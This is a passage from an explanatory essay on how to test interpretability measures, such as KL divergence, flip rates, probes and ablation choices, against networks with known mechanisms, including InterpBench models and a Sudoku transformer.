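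Some measures disagree because they are defined to measure different things. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks neurons by the effect of ablating them and, separately, by how well their activations predict a label. The rankings can differ because a neuron may contain information that the model doesn't use.

Even a single measure can rank heads differently depending on the prompt used for patching. Four heads in GPT-2 small help it complete the John and Mary sentences by attending to earlier occurrences of the current word. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), patching from a prompt with three unrelated names ranks one of these heads second, while patching from a prompt that replaces a key word with a similar one would leave all four outside the top 26.

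Two different rankings may also both be right. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) searched five Pythia models for the connections involved in copying sequences of common or rare tokens. The 75 searches selected different connections, even when they used the same kind of token. But the connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a shared core of connections recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

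Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether their tests could detect a real difference by running them on small transformers trained to copy after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these transformers, ablations had already confirmed that copying and answering from memory relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference. When two measures select different components, we should therefore check whether either set can perform the other's function before choosing between the measures.

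### Networks with a built-in mechanism

Comparing rankings with each other doesn't show which is correct. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Researchers therefore build networks whose mechanism they already know.

A tool called Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so we know what each component does. But compiled transformers are quite unlike trained ones, and most of their weights are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 more realistic transformers to follow known mechanisms, 85 of them from compiled programs. They patched matching steps in the mechanism and the network, and trained the network to respond as the mechanism did. They also patched components with no assigned step and penalised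 any change in the output.

Many of these steps compute something that the model never outputs. For example, the model that completes sentences like the one about John and Mary has a step that finds where a repeated name first occurred.

Gupta and colleagues patched each component and measured both how often the answer changed and a form of KL that compares the output with the correct answer. Both measures separated the components in the circuit from the rest. This result is partly circular, because training had penalised the other components for having an effect under the same kind of patch. Mean ablation, which the training did not use, also separated them, but zero ablation did not.

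Tan and colleagues added eight models to this collection and tested a method that searches for connections sufficient to preserve the intact model's output. On 16 models, its median score for distinguishing circuit connections from others was 0.950, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So a search guided only by the model's own output can recover a known mechanism, at least in small networks that do one task.

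Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested KL more directly. They took circuits from InterpBench and from earlier studies of language models, and replaced some of the parts with others to create many circuits of equal size. They gave each circuit two scores. One was the KL from the intact model's output after they had replaced the signals outside the circuit. The other was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on new prompts, which is 1 minus the flip rate. (For the task about years, they counted valid answers instead.)

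The table shows how often KL preferred the circuit that did worse on the new prompts, among pairs of altered circuits:

| Task | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives an object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Complete a year so that it is later than another | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Name the next parameter of a Python function | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
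| Complete an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Ten InterpBench models (range) | 0.7–16.3% | 1.1–21.6% | 8.4–70.2% |

With resample ablation, KL usually did much better than a coin toss at picking the better circuit. With zero ablation, it was sometimes no better than a coin toss, and its errors were larger. On the years, the circuit that KL wrongly preferred scored on average 1.2 points lower than the other circuit with resample ablation and 25.5 points lower with zero ablation.

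Geng and colleagues always used resample ablation to obtain the answers on new prompts, which gives the first column an advantage. The disagreement in the other columns is therefore partly between different ablations, rather than between KL and flips. Where both scores used resample ablation, they mostly agreed. The error rate was higher, between 13.2% and 24.4%, for circuits that automatic search methods had found in the four language-model tasks, which are the circuits a researcher would have to choose between.

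The replacement values caused at least some of the errors. In 96 of 100 selected cases where KL kept ranking the worse circuit higher, restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed the ranking.

A measure should also reject false explanations. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) applied over thirty measures to ten systems with known explanations, and to versions in which they had broken the match between system and explanation. Only measures based on interventions reliably distinguished matching explanations from mismatched ones, and only if they also intervened on the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant. KL and probe accuracy were among the measures that failed. KL was used in that study to compare the outputs of a system and its explanation without any intervention, so the result doesn't apply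 to KL after an ablation. It does apply to the claim that a head tags word class, so we should test that claim by intervening on the supposedly irrelevant heads as well.

### A puzzle whose rules provide the answers

We can also train a model in the ordinary way on a task whose rules determine what each internal step should produce. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) uses Sudoku, in which every row, column and three-by-three box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. The paper's eight-layer transformer learned from step-by-step solutions and solved 97.5% of new puzzles. It has a token for placing each digit in each cell, but none for "row 3 already contains a 7" or "only one digit is still possible in this cell".

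The rules determine whether such statements are true, but not which of them the model represents. Probes for the digit in each cell reached only 80% accuracy, while probes for whether a digit was present in a given row, column or box were perfectly accurate in the middle layers.

Kniazev and Fijalkow then mean-ablated three attention heads that each focus on one region of the board. This raised the logits of illegal placements in each head's own region by 0.94 to 1.69. In a control region of the same type, the logits fell by 0.11 to 0.22. General damage would be unlikely to produce opposite changes in two similar regions.

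The clearest result concerns 91 neurons in the last MLP, each of which is active when only one digit is still possible in a particular cell. On 1,000 boards with two such cells, the researchers ablated the one or two neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill. The logit of the correct digit in that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other cell rose by 0.66.

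The two cells are on the same board, in the same forward pass, and both need the function. They differ only in which neurons serve them, which makes this a better control than comparing separate sets of inputs. The last MLP has no later layers that could make up for the loss, so an effect this clean is less likely for a component in the middle of a network.

The experiment also shows how KL and flips can exaggerate damage. Suppose the intact model gives two correct placements probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Changing their logit difference by 12.1, as the ablation did on average, gives a KL of about 6.3 nats and flips the prediction. But the new prediction is equally correct, because the two cells can be filled in either order.

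Kniazev and Fijalkow saw something similar when they patched the probe directions so that the model would treat a digit as already present in a cell's row, column and box. In layers 3 and 4, the top prediction changed in 99% of cases, but 73% to 76% of the new predictions were legal on the original board. The top prediction changed at least 95% of the time at every layer, including early ones where the representation had not yet stabilized, so this measure doesn't help to locate the representation. Patching random directions by the same amount would show how many of these changes depend on the content of the patch.

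### Hiding a label that exists

Few tasks have rules as strict as Sudoku's. We could test measures more widely by taking a function that has an output, hiding that output from the analyst, and checking whether measures that don't use the output find the right components.

In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) ran an experiment on handwritten digits that comes close. They grouped the ten digits into five pairs and trained a small network to name only the pair, so the network had no output for "3", only one for 3 and its partner. They then used 30 pictures of 3s to train a mask that selects which connections to ablate. The aim was to make the network fail on 3s while preserving its performance on other digits.

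Removing 400 of about 38,000 connections reduced accuracy on new pictures of 3s from nearly perfect to 21%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 99% to 97%. So the network could lose its ability to classify 3s without losing the output that 3s share with another digit.

The experiment did not test any measure that works without labels, because the researchers told the search which pictures were 3s. The average accuracy for the other digits may also hide a larger drop on the partner digit. If all the errors fell on that digit, and the nine digits were equally common, its accuracy would have dropped by about 18 points. The result also does not show that the network has a detector for 3s, since removing connections from the pixels that 3s typically cover might have the same effect.

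A full hidden-label test could use an ordinary classifier with ten outputs:

1. Ablate each component and measure the change in the logit difference between "3" and "5" on pictures of both digits. This gives the true ranking.
2. Add together the probabilities of "3" and "5", and give a second analyst only the nine resulting outputs.
3. Have this analyst rank the components by KL, flip rate, a downstream probe and a behavioural battery, without seeing the true ranking.
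4. Calculate the rank correlation between each of these rankings and the true one, using new pictures and matched controls.

Suppose the intact classifier gives a picture probabilities of 0.90 for "3", 0.05 for "5" and 0.05 for everything else, and an ablation swaps the first two. The KL over all ten outputs is 2.46 nats. If "3" and "5" are merged into one output, its probability is 0.95 before and after the ablation, so the KL is zero and no prediction flips. Merging outputs never increases the KL. After merging, KL and flips would miss a component that only separates 3s from 5s, but a probe for the two digits might still detect it. KL could still do fairly well if most components that separate 3s from 5s also help with other digits, and the test would show whether they do.

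Parts of this test already exist. In the experiments on true and false statements and on the hidden Markov model, checking the output showed that a probe alone could identify the wrong directions.

Even a measure that passes might fail on a function that never had an output. Training rewards the ten-output classifier for carrying the difference between 3 and 5 to its last layer, but it doesn't reward the network with paired labels for doing so if the two digits share a label. Running the test on both kinds of network would show whether this matters. A measure that passes could still fail elsewhere, but if it fails where the answer is known, there is little reason to believe it in other cases.

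### From a disagreement to the next experiment

When two measures disagree, the cheapest first step is to repeat both with a different replacement value. If the disagreement remains, its pattern suggests what to test next:

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| High KL, few flips | The original predictions had wide margins, or the ablation made them more confident. | Measure the change in margin. Repeat on close predictions, with and without a need for the function. |
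| Many flips, low KL | The original predictions were close, so a small disturbance was enough. | Compare with repeated runs of the intact model and with matched controls. Check whether the flips go in the direction the function predicts. |
| Probe reading falls, behaviour holds | The model doesn't use the property on these inputs, reads another copy of it, or compensates through self-repair. | Train a new probe, choose inputs that depend on the property, and ablate the component together with likely backups. |
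| Battery shows a deficit, probe reading holds | The component uses the property after the point where the probe reads it, or does something else that the test needs. | Move the probe to a later layer. Patch the component between inputs that differ only in the property, and add a test with the same format that doesn't need it. |
| Everything falls at once | The ablation caused general damage, or many functions depend on the component. | Use a gentler replacement value and a shuffled change of the same size. Then look for matched inputs on which only the function in question is unnecessary. |
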